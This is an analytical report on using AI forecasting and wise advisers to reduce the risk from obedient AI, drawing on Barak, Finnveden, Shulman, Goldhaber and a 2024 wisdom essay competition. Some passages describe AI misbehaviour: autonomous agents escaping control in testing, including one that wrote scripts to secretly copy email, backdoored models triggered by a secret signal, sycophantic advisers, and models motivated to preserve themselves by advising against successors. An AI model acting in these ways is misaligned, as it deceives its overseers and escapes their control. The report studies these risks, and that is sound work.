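# AI for epistemics and wisdom as a safety strategy for obedient AI

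## Obedient AI and the risk that obedience leaves

AI for epistemics is the use of artificial intelligence to help people find out what is true, foresee the consequences of their actions and examine their own reasoning. Some writers on AI safety propose it as protection against the danger that an AI system does exactly what its owners ask and the request is catastrophic. Much technical work on AI safety aims to stop systems from acting against the people in charge of them. If that work succeeded, those people would be as capable of foolish decisions as before and would have far more powerful means of carrying them out. Supporters of the strategy therefore want tools for forecasting, reasoning and reflection to be in use before AI lets anyone make irreversible mistakes. Whether the tools would help depends a good deal on whether such catastrophes come from poor judgment or from conflicting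 interests, which supporters and critics dispute.

### Principals, intent alignment and obedience

A principal is a person or organization whose instructions developers build an AI system to follow, such as a user, a company or a ministry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a widely used account of what makes an AI aligned with its principal. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment, a name that distinguishes it from broader uses of "alignment" that also require an AI to have good values.

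Christiano uses "trying" to refer to the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, it is still aligned because it is trying to do what H wants. An aligned assistant may also fail to see that an action has a terrible side effect, build an unaligned AI while trying to build another aligned one, or even make moral errors. Christiano deliberately defines alignment this narrowly because he thinks that working out which thing is right is less urgent than getting an AI to try, and probably needs different techniques. The epistemic strategy addresses the problem he set aside.

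He also concedes that the definition is imprecise, and that "what H wants" is its most troublesome part. A person may want something that they would not want if they knew its consequences, and it is not obvious which of these preferences an obedient AI should follow.

In this report, an obedient AI is an intent-aligned AI that follows its principal's instructions even when it judges them morally wrong. It can still ask the principal to clarify an instruction or warn them about it. Obedient-AI risk is the risk of catastrophe that remains when AI faithfully does what its principals ask.

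### A disastrous order

Suppose that a head of government learns that a rival state is automating its missile forces. He has an obedient AI that is better than any staff of engineers, and he orders it to build a weapons network that detects an attack and fires back within seconds, without an officer's approval. The AI follows what he means rather than the literal wording of his order. It asks which targets are off limits, keeps to the budget and reports the test results truthfully. A year later the network is in service and does what he wanted. The rival could now lose its forces before its officers have time to decide on a response, so it stops requiring their approval as well. Then a sensor fault causes one network to fire, the other fires back, and millions of people die in an exchange that neither government chose.

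He might equally have told the system to automate AI research at his national laboratory and overtake the rival within a year. The system might then have trained a successor much larger than any previous model, and nobody has seen how a model of that size behaves. Christiano already lists this kind of failure, in which an aligned assistant accidentally builds an unaligned AI.

On Christiano's account, a faithful assistant would often have spoken up. An aligned AI also tries to do what its principal wants when deciding whether to ask a question, so it weighs how important the decision is, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the interruption would be. A system that foresaw the missile exchange, and knew that the head of government would be horrified by it, would serve him badly by keeping quiet. So something else must go wrong for the disaster to happen. The system might fail to foresee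 the rival's response, or misjudge whether to raise it. It might warn him and not be believed. Or he might believe the warning and want the network anyway. Better foresight and better-founded trust could help in every case except the last.

### Barak's case for obedience

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wants AI to be obedient but says that obedience is not enough. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he counts the technical problem of alignment as solved once people can train systems of any level of intelligence to have two properties. First, the systems follow both the intent and the wording of the principles, regulations and instructions they receive, and have no other goal. Second, people can get a faithful account of what a system observed, what it did and why, by asking it, reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or examining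 its internals. Neither property requires a system to love humanity or makes it unable to carry out harmful instructions. Barak also does not expect perfection. He compares alignment to cryptography, where a longer key cuts an attacker's chance of success exponentially but real systems still have bugs.

An earlier essay, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), explains why he does not ask for more. He prefers an AI with what he calls "robust reasonable compliance" to one whose primary objective is human welfare, because the latter might reason its way to the view that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for everyone. He points out that countries rely on long, tedious bodies of law, and on courts to settle the contradictions, rather than deriving their conduct from a few axioms. When the rules don't settle a case, he wants the system to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable,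 and he does not want it to be an expert ethicist.

Barak also argues that people trust doctors and lawyers partly because those professions keep to a code even when a member believes that breaking it would serve the greater good. His example of professionals departing from such a code is a June 2020 letter in which over 1,000 American healthcare professionals supported protests against racism during the pandemic but not protests against stay-at-home orders. Trust in physicians fell substantially over the following years. The principle does not depend on this example, which is weaker because the pandemic gave people many other reasons to lose trust in physicians.

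Barak acknowledges that his obedience-based approach rules out an AI that would act as Stanislav Petrov did. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. Barak thinks this drawback is worth accepting so that AI follows the rules and people write them, revise them and decide when to break them. He leaves open who those people are, and grants that somebody could write a specification that amounts to "do maximum harm".

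The balance of power among AI systems is supposed to contain such a person. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak sets two conditions for living safely alongside badly directed AI. The vast majority of the computing power that runs AI must go to systems "faithful and obedient to responsible actors", and people must do the work that shifts the balance between attack and defence towards the defender. The first condition depends heavily on whether the AI's principals are responsible. The head of government in the example came to office lawfully and meant to protect his country, and most people would have called him responsible until he gave the order.

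Barak then lists four dangers of the transition to powerful AI:

- an "uncanny valley" of alignment, in which systems become obedient enough to deploy and people discover the exceptions too late (he worries about this partial success more than about total failure);
- a literal arms race;
- a surveillance state;
- social upheaval, if the early losers from AI outnumber the early winners.

He includes "overly obedient AI" among the scenarios that would make these worse. Governments are unlikely to deploy a system that would leak to the press, as Edward Snowden and Mark Felt did, or disobey, as Petrov did. Yet such disobedient employees have been essential to protecting humanity. Without AI, the head of government would have needed thousands of engineers, officers and clerks for the missile network, any of whom could have stalled, resigned or talked to a journalist.

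Barak also describes both turns in the story. A state that develops a weapon gives its adversaries a motive to do the same and proof that it is possible. If a state removes people from the chain of command over lethal weapons, it risks a catastrophe caused by a bug, a hack or a misaligned system.

He suggests that governments keep people involved in high-stakes decisions and make sure they do not become rubber stamps. He also suggests that every AI in government service follow a specification that puts the constitution and other laws first, and that its prompts and messages be open to freedom-of-information requests. The AI would then refuse orders on legal rather than moral grounds. This would help a lot against a president who wants to spy on the opposition. It would not have stopped the missile network if the order to build it was lawful, as orders to build weapons usually are.

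Barak says he is optimistic about training obedient systems but does not defend this view, and a reader challenged him on it in the comments. The reader argued that developers might make a system very capable at tasks nobody can check, through transfer from easier tasks or through flawed feedback that still teaches the skill. Such a system would be able to follow instructions but might not do so. Barak replied that he hoped for empirical progress on the question more than for debate.

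AI obedience is, for now, an assumption. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem, and Anthropic and Meta have both reported break-ins by their own systems. Two days after the suit, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

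### Where the risk falls among DeepMind's four areas

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have a classification against which to set these dangers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the routes to severe harm by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent, because different culprits call for different countermeasures. They separate four areas:

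- Misuse: a user intentionally has the AI cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer.
- Mistakes: a short sequence of the AI's outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the AI did not know that it would.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

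They add that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

Barak's uncanny valley involves misalignment, or mistakes in cases where the system did not know what it was doing. Perfect obedience would remove the misalignment but not the mistakes. The arms race and social upheaval are structural risks. The surveillance state is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues include unprecedented surveillance and the entrenchment of dictatorships among their structural examples, but they also describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, and a government that watches its citizens generally intends to. That sounds more like misuse. However, misuse requires a user who goes against the developer's wishes, and a government that builds its own system, or buys one from a willing supplier, is not going against those wishes.

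The missile network falls into the same gap. It is not misalignment, since the system did as it was told, and it is not misuse if a state laboratory developed the system for this purpose. It looks more like a mistake if the system failed to foresee the rival's response. Shah and colleagues single out military applications and the development of harmful technologies as the two settings in which a mistake could most plausibly do severe harm. But they limit mistakes to outputs over a period short enough that the surrounding world stays roughly constant, and the network took a year and changed the rival's behaviour. The escalation between the two states is structural, except that one man might have prevented it by not giving the order.

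The classification suits a company that has to choose its own countermeasures, and Shah and colleagues propose countermeasures only for misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely, and structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little to supply. Against misuse they propose training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting access to vetted users, monitoring, and security against theft. These measures protect a developer's system from outsiders but do little to prevent misuse by a principal whom the developer means to serve.

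### Advice as a complement to alignment

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true, foresee consequences or examine their own reasoning. Modest ones already exist. Shah and colleagues cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that access to a language-model assistant significantly improved people's forecasts. Shah and colleagues suggest that an assistant can help by prompting people to spell out their reasoning, consider other viewpoints and calibrate their judgments, even when its own knowledge is imperfect. They list this among the benefits of advanced AI, alongside education and scientific discovery, not among their defences against severe harm. The epistemic strategy goes further by treating it as a defence.

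An AI adviser is an AI system that informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. The same model could advise the head of government and later carry out his orders. Before he gave any order, the model would have had questions to answer as an adviser, such as how the rival would probably respond within a year or how often sensors of this type raise false alarms.

Wisdom, in this literature, means thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, including errors about what to aim for. The head of government errs about means if the network leaves his country less safe than before, and about ends if he makes his country unassailable and then finds that he has given up something he valued more. Failures to act also count as errors, such as never thinking to make an arms-control offer. The definition does not cover how to train a system to have this quality.

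Jordan Arel, who writes on AI and existential risk, gives the plainest statement of why wisdom might complement intent alignment. Arel uses "artificial wisdom" for AI that substantially increases the wisdom in the world, either by making people wiser or by acting wisely itself. Arel then asks what happens in worlds that have artificial wisdom, aligned AI, both, or neither.

| | Without artificial wisdom | With artificial wisdom |
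|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | AI pursues worthless goals outside human control, and humanity is lost. | AI outside human control pursues good goals. It may guide people gradually, or remake the world at once without their consent. |
| With alignment | People direct powerful AI with whatever judgment they already have. They may do well, or may steer it into a dystopia or a future far worse than it could have been. | AI acts as a wise adviser, helps people choose good goals and leaves them the final say. |

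Obedient AI belongs in the bottom row. Intent alignment determines whether the system carries out its orders, and wisdom affects which orders it receives, so progress on one does not remove the need for the other. This part of the argument seems right.

The table shows less than it appears to, though, because if wisdom means avoiding large errors, more of it helps almost by definition. The hard questions are whether anyone can build a wise adviser and whether its users could tell it from one that merely sounds wise. Arel recognises the second difficulty and warns that an adviser with only narrow or deceptive wisdom could make people less careful and leave them worse off than no adviser. Even in the bottom right cell, people make the final decision, so the head of government may listen to an excellent forecast and still sign the order.

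Arel adds that the gain depends on whose wisdom improves, and is greatest close to whoever controls the AI. Good advisers in a million homes will not prevent the missile network if the man who orders it never consults one, unless some of the people in those homes can stop him.

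## The case for improving the judgment of those whom AI obeys

Supporters of the epistemic strategy usually start from the belief that hardly anyone in power wants a catastrophe. Lukas Finnveden, an AI risk researcher, argues this most directly in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks that most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, comes from "unforced errors", or avoidable mistakes, because many powerful people underestimate the risk even though almost none of them want a takeover. He says his own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. Beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

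He makes a similar argument about human extinction. The vast majority of powerful people don't want it, and he strongly suspects they could stop those who do from causing it. He also expects better tools to correct errors about what to aim for, by helping people imagine the practical consequences of a moral principle or see which of their moral disagreements rest on disputed facts.

The halving is Finnveden's personal estimate. He does not derive it from data or say what probability he starts from. The estimate also assumes that people have calibrated beliefs, whereas epistemic tools can only make such beliefs more likely. Suppose that the overall chance of a takeover is 10%, that it would be 5% if leaders had calibrated beliefs, and that leaders have a 10% chance of acquiring them. If good tools raised that chance to 30%, the risk of takeover would fall from 10% to about 8.9%. This reduction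 would still be well worth having, but it is far less than half. The real effect might be smaller still, because leaders with calibrated beliefs about AI would probably govern well in other ways too, which would account for some of the lower risk.

Takeover is also a failure of obedience, so the estimate does not directly measure the risk from obedient AI. It is still relevant if a principal orders an obedient system to automate AI research, as the head of government might. The claim about extinction applies more directly to obedient AI, but Finnveden does not quantify it.

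### Why the timing might matter

If leaders were going to get good advice anyway, there would be less reason to hurry. Finnveden thinks the way a society forms beliefs can become set early, for better or worse, though he considers his arguments for this weaker than his argument that beliefs matter.

Part of his reasoning is that good and bad methods of inquiry reinforce themselves. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but when their methods are poor, they can't easily tell which new methods would be better. Some make honest mistakes, while others prefer one conclusion and the uncertainty lets them believe it while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. Better methods would reduce the uncertainty and make the next improvement easier to recognise.

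People may also accept a method more readily before they know its results. Anyone who sincerely holds a belief will expect a truthful method to support it. Once a forecasting system contradicts a party's platform, that party has a reason to attack the system. Finnveden calls the period before the results are known a "veil of ignorance" and wants people to agree on methods during it, though he grants that someone who already distrusts a similar method may refuse.

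In the earlier *Project ideas* (2024), he suggests a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to advise on policy. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s to make Congress less dependent on a budget office led by a presidential appointee. He cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that its forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals. This is some evidence that a non-partisan adviser can keep its reputation, although a legislature can still ignore forecasts that are credible.

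AI companies' choices also matter. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden imagines one future in which companies keep improving their systems as forecasters and strategic analysts and share those abilities with other institutions, and another in which they use their systems almost entirely for technical research. Even in the second future, he expects very capable systems to eventually make good advisers, but leaders could make serious mistakes in the meantime. He admits that he may be able to imagine both futures only because of his ignorance.

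Finnveden's best reason for urgency is that advice may improve more slowly than the dangers it concerns. He points out that current AI methods benefit from strong feedback, and that inventing a frightening technology probably provides more of it than working out how to handle one. A weapon test gives a result within days, but it may take ten years to find out whether advice about a treaty was right. Without a deliberate effort to improve advice, the weapon may well arrive before good advice on handling it. Whether such an effort could change that is a separate question.

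### A leader withdraws an order

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to produce its intended effect. The simplest one for epistemic tools needs only one principal:

1. A principal considers an order that would lead to a catastrophe he does not want.
2. He consults an AI adviser before the order takes effect.
3. The adviser foresees the catastrophe and explains how it would happen.
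4. The principal believes the forecast.
5. He withdraws the order or changes it.

The head of government who wants an automated missile network might first ask how often it could fire by mistake. If its sensors produce a convincing false alarm once in a hundred years on average, the chance of at least one in twenty years is about 18%, and he may think that his country faces worse odds without the network.

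The adviser then warns him that the rival will probably automate too, and that with two such networks, the chance of at least one raising a false alarm in twenty years is about 33%. He could instead make his missiles harder to destroy in a first strike, or offer the rival an agreement under which both sides keep their officers' approval. Either would protect his country better than the network, so he drops the order. This did not require the adviser to refuse anything or the head of government to become more moral.

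Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Finnveden credits with many of his ideas, gives a longer example in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He imagines the COVID-19 pandemic in a world where leaders had AI advisers they trusted. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have told China's top leadership what was happening at lower levels and how badly an epidemic would damage the party. Local officials could have followed the adviser's recommendations and cited that advice if they were blamed later.

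The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test and meanwhile stopped others from testing. Shulman thinks a trusted adviser would have shown the president how the pandemic threatened his re-election and which objections to overrule. Governments could also have seen that spending at least ten times more on early vaccine production would pay for itself. If a vaccine had failed, politicians could have pointed to the forecast that justified buying it.

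Shulman has the benefit of hindsight here, and in most of his cases the leader's interest coincides with the public's. His account also suggests that a lack of foresight was not the main problem. Many specialists already expected another serious pandemic, and coronaviruses were a leading candidate, yet governments spent far less than he thinks the risk justified.

The weakest step is therefore the principal's belief in the forecast, since he can easily put off acting on a warning he doubts. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, put the sceptic's view to him that people disbelieve sources with excellent records and that politics is about power as well as understanding. Shulman replied that a leader need not persuade everybody. He said the top leaders of China or the United States could have systems that their own allies built or checked, and would have a reason to listen because they want policies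 that are popular or effective. They could also use AI to find out where officials were holding up their decisions.

Finnveden's Forethought essay gives a related answer to the objection that few institutions ever took up human forecasting. He guesses that forecasting methods are useful, but not enough for a newcomer who uses them to easily beat an experienced professional who doesn't. Professions are also slow to change their habits. But AI developers already measure their systems numerically, and AI should eventually have enough other advantages over human experts to give institutions strong incentives to switch. Finnveden also wants developers to offer forecasts to important institutions early, to build a track record.

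These replies are fairly convincing for a leader who wants to know the truth, but less so for one who chooses an adviser because it agrees with him. A system built by a president's allies is easier for him to trust but also more likely to share their mistakes.

A leader may also wonder why he should believe an AI system about the dangers of AI. Finnveden accepts that people who fear misalignment should trust AI advice less. But he thinks the advice could still help if people had aligned their current systems and were worried about more capable ones, or if they could check the answers they relied on. The head of government could then ask his current system about the risks of training a much larger successor.

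### Rivals come to expect the same things

A well-advised leader may still give a dangerous order if he expects his rival to give the same one first. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose a remedy in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They suggest that AI systems with strong track records, if the parties trusted them enough, could "help to align expectations between parties". Together with the other tools they describe, this gives a second theory of change:

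1. Two rival states have AI forecasts that both of them trust.
2. Each comes to expect the same results from a race, and learns that the other does too.
3. They find terms that both prefer to racing.
4. Each can check that the other is keeping to the terms, so the agreement holds.

Accurate forecasts would not be enough to stop every AI race. Finnveden worries about states that see losing to a rival as worse than winning by about as much as an AI takeover would be worse than losing. Such states might judge the risk of takeover correctly and race anyway. He is still fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put that risk at 20% or more.

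A simple model shows what this optimism requires. Let victory be worth 1 to a state, defeat 0 and takeover −1. Suppose the risk of takeover is the same whether one state races or both do. If there is no takeover, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither races, there is no takeover and each is equally likely to win later. The table gives the expected value for one state.

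| | Takeover risk of 20% | Takeover risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both race | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Its rival races alone | −0.2 | −0.4 |

When the risk is 20%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing about the risk does not solve it, because each state still gains by cheating. When the risk is 40%, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. It should hold back if it is confident that the rival will too, and race otherwise, as in a stag hunt. A shared forecast could help a great deal in that case, because each state mainly needs to know that the other has understood the danger. In this model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 25%, but that threshold depends on the values assigned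 to victory and defeat.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest different AI tools for reaching agreements and for keeping them. Automated negotiators could consider more possible deals than diplomats have time for, and could process each side's secrets without revealing them. AI arms inspectors could check compliance without leaking sensitive information, and sufficiently robust systems might enforce parts of a treaty. They also warn that better coordination tools could help a small clique take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or let humanity bind itself to choices before it is wise enough to choose well.

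This whole chain depends on rivals trusting the same forecasts, which is its weakest step. Shulman thinks the problem would be relatively easy once AI is a mature technology, because each state could train its own adviser from textbook knowledge. The problem is harder early on, when one state or company is far ahead. The leader may not want to hand over the model that gives it much of its bargaining power. The state that is behind cannot easily test a model it did not build. A developer can train a system to behave normally until it meets a secret signal and then turn against its user, and even full access to the source code might not reveal this.

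One of Shulman's answers is for computer scientists from rival parties and countries to each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its internals to find out what it represents as true. If all the models agree, a bystander does not have to trust any one group. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions reaching the same conclusions about the age of the dinosaurs. The shared answer could serve as a Schelling point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to do so. Finnveden likewise wants groups with different politics to train their own truth-seeking systems and see how far the systems converge.

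There is already a little evidence of convergence. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, observes in *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) that language models from American, European and Chinese companies give similar answers to most factual questions. He thinks systems that organise the world's knowledge could help competing actors find outcomes that benefit them all. However, he calls the effects of better knowledge unpredictable and says only that he would bet on them being good.

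The similarity he describes is only weak evidence that forecasts of an AI race can be trusted. He attributes it to the models having absorbed extensive information about the same world, but models that learn from similar material can pick up the same errors. There is also only one history from which to learn to forecast war and the world economy, as Shulman notes when he discusses how to train forecasting systems.

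For the early, unequal case, Shulman suggests that the weaker state use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger state's AI. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it. If the stronger system has to show its evidence, answer consistently and follow strict rules of reasoning, it may be unable to get a lie past a less capable judge. Shulman expects this to recover only part of the benefit of a model that both sides trust, but it might be enough for a few critical questions, such as whether a proposed limit on AI training would really prevent a dangerous system.

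### Everyone knows that everyone has heard the warning

Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* extends the argument from two rivals to the whole world. Goldhaber is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress accelerates rapidly. He assumes that people turn to AI advisers they trust, and that these advisers deserve that trust because they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. He also assumes that the advisers share enough of a foundation for different advisers and people to trust one another's reasoning.

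Goldhaber wonders whether the last premise might follow from the second. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem shows that perfectly rational people who start with the same prior probabilities cannot knowingly disagree about the chance of an event, even if they have seen different evidence. But Goldhaber does not assume that the advisers are perfectly rational, so he states the premise separately. His theory of change then runs as follows:

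1. People and governments come to rely on advisers whose methods are sound and shared.
2. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers recognise this and warn their principals.
3. Each principal realises that the others have received the same warning.
4. Because everyone expects the others to act on it, they can coordinate to avoid the danger.

The third step creates common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Someone with doubts about a race may stay quiet because he thinks no one shares them. A government may keep racing because it thinks its rivals have not noticed the danger. Common knowledge would remove both reasons.

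In "Public Preference Cascades", one of Goldhaber's two scenarios, everyone in the world has a trusted adviser that serves their considered interests instead of flattering them. Most people would lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and their advisers tell them so. The advisers also reason that other people with good advisers will reach similar conclusions. Once a supermajority of people know that they agree, their shared opposition stops the race more effectively than a poll or petition could.

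"Stable Game Theory" considers advisers to governments that might otherwise sabotage one another's AI systems to stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage. Good advisers help each government understand its situation, the consequences of its possible moves, and which hardware and institutions would let states verify an agreement. This makes governments less likely to make a dangerous move through misunderstanding, and it makes cooperation possible.

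Goldhaber does not predict that either scenario will happen in just this way. He claims that the advisers would counsel against an intelligence explosion "if and only if" it is a real danger. This is too strong, because sound reasoning from incomplete evidence can still miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. He needs only the weaker claim that advisers would usually estimate the danger better than people do without them.

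He insists that nobody should build advisers to argue for a chosen policy. If developers write the conclusion in advance, he says, "the trust and ability to coordinate is gone". Wise advisers might not even agree that humanity should halt the development of superintelligence. This restriction is important because many of the people who want such advisers already have a view about AI. If a safety organisation trained an adviser to recommend a pause and a rival government found out, that government would have good reason to ignore all of the adviser's warnings, even correct ones.

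The same worry applies to an argument that Goldhaber quotes in a later essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*. David Mannheim, a researcher on AI policy, argues that AI systems have an incentive to avoid building their successors, because companies will discard the older models. A system with that incentive might well advise against an intelligence explosion, but its principal should discount the advice, as an employer would discount a worker's warning against hiring a replacement. An obedient AI with no wish to preserve itself would be a more credible adviser. Goldhaber also quotes Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy. Dai suggests instead that strategically competent systems might recognise that they are not good enough at alignment or philosophy to improve themselves safely, and might help people arrange a pause.

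Goldhaber lists six reasons to doubt his own picture:

- **Sycophancy.** Advisers may entrench what each person already believes, with arguments that are convincing but not wise.
- **Validation.** It may be too hard to check whether their advice is wise and accurate. Goldhaber takes it as given that they will produce good answers.
- **Bias.** Ideology may influence the advice, particularly about AI, since many developers have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risk.
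- **Truth-washing.** Many groups will claim to have built a truthful AI, and people may not be able to pick out the ones that have.
- **Disempowerment.** Reliance on advisers may be the start of a slide towards people no longer making the decisions.
- **Speed.** Building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building more capable AI.

The *Offramp* essay adds the danger of fragmentation. If different groups listen to advisers with different views and tolerances for risk, some will hold back and others will race ahead. Goldhaber says this would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. He proposes what he calls meta-systems, such as improved scientific institutions and structured debate, to bring conflicting advice together. He expects these to be easier to steer towards good reasoning than the models themselves.

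Validation is the most serious of these difficulties, because the rest of the chain amplifies whatever the advisers conclude. If the advisers shared a mistake, everyone would hear it from a trusted source and know that everyone else had heard it too. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) concedes that epistemic tools could systematically mislead people without seeking power. It also identifies a regress in using AI to judge AI, since small errors in the first judges may grow as other systems build on them.

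A reader's comment on the *Offramp* essay gives a reason why AI advice may be hardest to validate where it matters most. Current AI needs far more data than people do to learn something, so it can become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, while lagging behind in philosophy and long-term strategy. How to handle an intelligence explosion is a question of long-term strategy. If good advice about it required AI that learned from as little data as people do, building that AI might also speed up the dangerous capabilities it was meant to warn about.

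Goldhaber answers that economic incentives will keep making models more capable, but that trust and shared methods depend on evaluations, audits and institutions, which people can still choose to build. He proposes tests of whether a system has the reasoning habits of a good adviser, and a shared, readable body of knowledge from which different systems could reason. Such tests could catch flattery or inconsistency quite early, but they would be less useful for judging whether a system with good habits is right about an unprecedented event.

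## The case for wise AI advisers, and the case for clever ones only

A leader can get accurate answers from an AI adviser and still make a disastrous choice if he asks the wrong questions or pursues the wrong aim. The head of government dropped his missile network only because his adviser brought up the rival's response without being asked. Some authors therefore want advisers that help people choose their aims and notice what they have overlooked. Others think AI should reason carefully in steps people can check, and that people should supply the wisdom for now.

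### The 2024 competition

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* starts from the premise that AI will create new high-stakes situations, and that people will choose better if they have good thinking to draw on. At some point most of that thinking may have to come from AI. For any given level of general ability, an AI system's wisdom might keep up with its cleverness or fall behind it, and Cotton-Barratt worries about a world in which it falls behind.

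Cotton-Barratt's example of something smart but not wise is a plan whose steps each follow cleverly from the last but which defeats its original purpose. The missile network fits this description, since each gain in speed makes sense but the country ends up in more danger. He also considers it wise to notice a mistaken assumption in the concepts people are using.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying ‘wisdom’*, connects this worry to obedient AI. Even if well-intentioned people make very capable AI intent-aligned, they will face unfamiliar decisions where a mistake could be irreversible. His example is acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices. He says that making AI wiser before anyone takes such decisions sounds sensible but leaves open which kinds of wisdom those decisions require.

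The competition drew 90 entries, many of which tried to answer that question. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for essays that distinguish direct from amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation means solving a problem by searching through the options on the spot, as a chess player does when working out what follows from each move. Amortised optimisation means applying the results of past experience and computation, as the player does when recognising a strong move at a glance. Laine thinks a lot of wisdom is amortised, with much of it coming from traditions and written knowledge that people have refined over generations.

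This account gives some reason to doubt that we can get wise advice about AI. Laine argues that accumulated experience is more useful when the world changes slowly, so it will probably become less important as AI speeds up change. For example, eighty years of experience with nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide to two automated missile networks. He suggests using AI to simulate new strategic problems, but thinks it will be harder for AI to help people who are looking at a problem in the wrong way altogether.

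David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, objected that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. An arrow-maker who knows that his method has survived many generations of trial and error has a good reason to keep it, but someone who copies his ancestors out of superstition does not. Both rely on amortised optimisation. Manley thinks the difference is whether a person has consciously checked that the practice still makes sense, which takes explicit reasoning. This seems a good objection to defining wisdom as amortised optimisation, though Laine also accepts that it isn't sufficient for wisdom.

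Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won $6,000, tries to define philosophy and wisdom precisely enough for people to automate them. It treats philosophy as the search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately, and wisdom as a check on one's own rules for making decisions. An ordinary planning rule, E → A, takes a desired state of the environment, E, and outputs the actions, A, that should bring it about. A wise rule, (E → A) → E, takes the planning rule itself and outputs a prediction of what will really happen to someone who follows it.

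Suppose someone with an early appointment is reading at one in the morning. He reasons, correctly, that another fifteen minutes will make no difference, and he repeats this reasoning until 6:40. A week later, the same argument looks just as good in the same situation, but if he is wise, he remembers that it kept him up all night and goes to bed.

Ruthenis also imagines a pacifist who can earn a million dollars each time he takes a pill that makes him 1% more willing to kill. Ten pills seem harmless, and he could give the ten million dollars to charity. But after taking them he would be 10% more willing to kill, and might then find 20% acceptable. A government that removes human checks from its weapons one at a time runs a similar risk, because each change can alter what its officials regard as normal.

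Two other judges, Linh Chi Nguyen and Bradford Saad, advised reading this essay critically, since it states many of its claims more confidently than its arguments support. Manley thought it described one thing wise people characteristically do, which is probably the right way to read it.

In a runner-up entry, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley argue most directly that information is not enough. They recommend that governments get systems that answer the questions officials should have asked, as well as the ones they did. Such systems might first summarise what human experts think and later start to reframe the discussion.

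The competition produced definitions and proposals but little evidence. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a judge who runs the AI research company Elicit, wanted work with better concepts, sound reasoning, and a connection to experiments or working systems. He estimated that the essays averaged between one and one and a half of these three.

### Wisdom as thinking about one's own thinking

Psychologists had already studied wisdom in people, and their account is close to Ruthenis's. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that people need wisdom for intractable problems, which analytic techniques can't solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves values with no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because it lies far outside anyone's experience, and all three apply to the missile network.

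According to Johnson and colleagues, wise people use two types of strategy. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself. They include rules of thumb and narratives, which are causal stories about how a situation might develop. For example, a political consultant might imagine that his candidate has lost the election and work out what could have caused the defeat.

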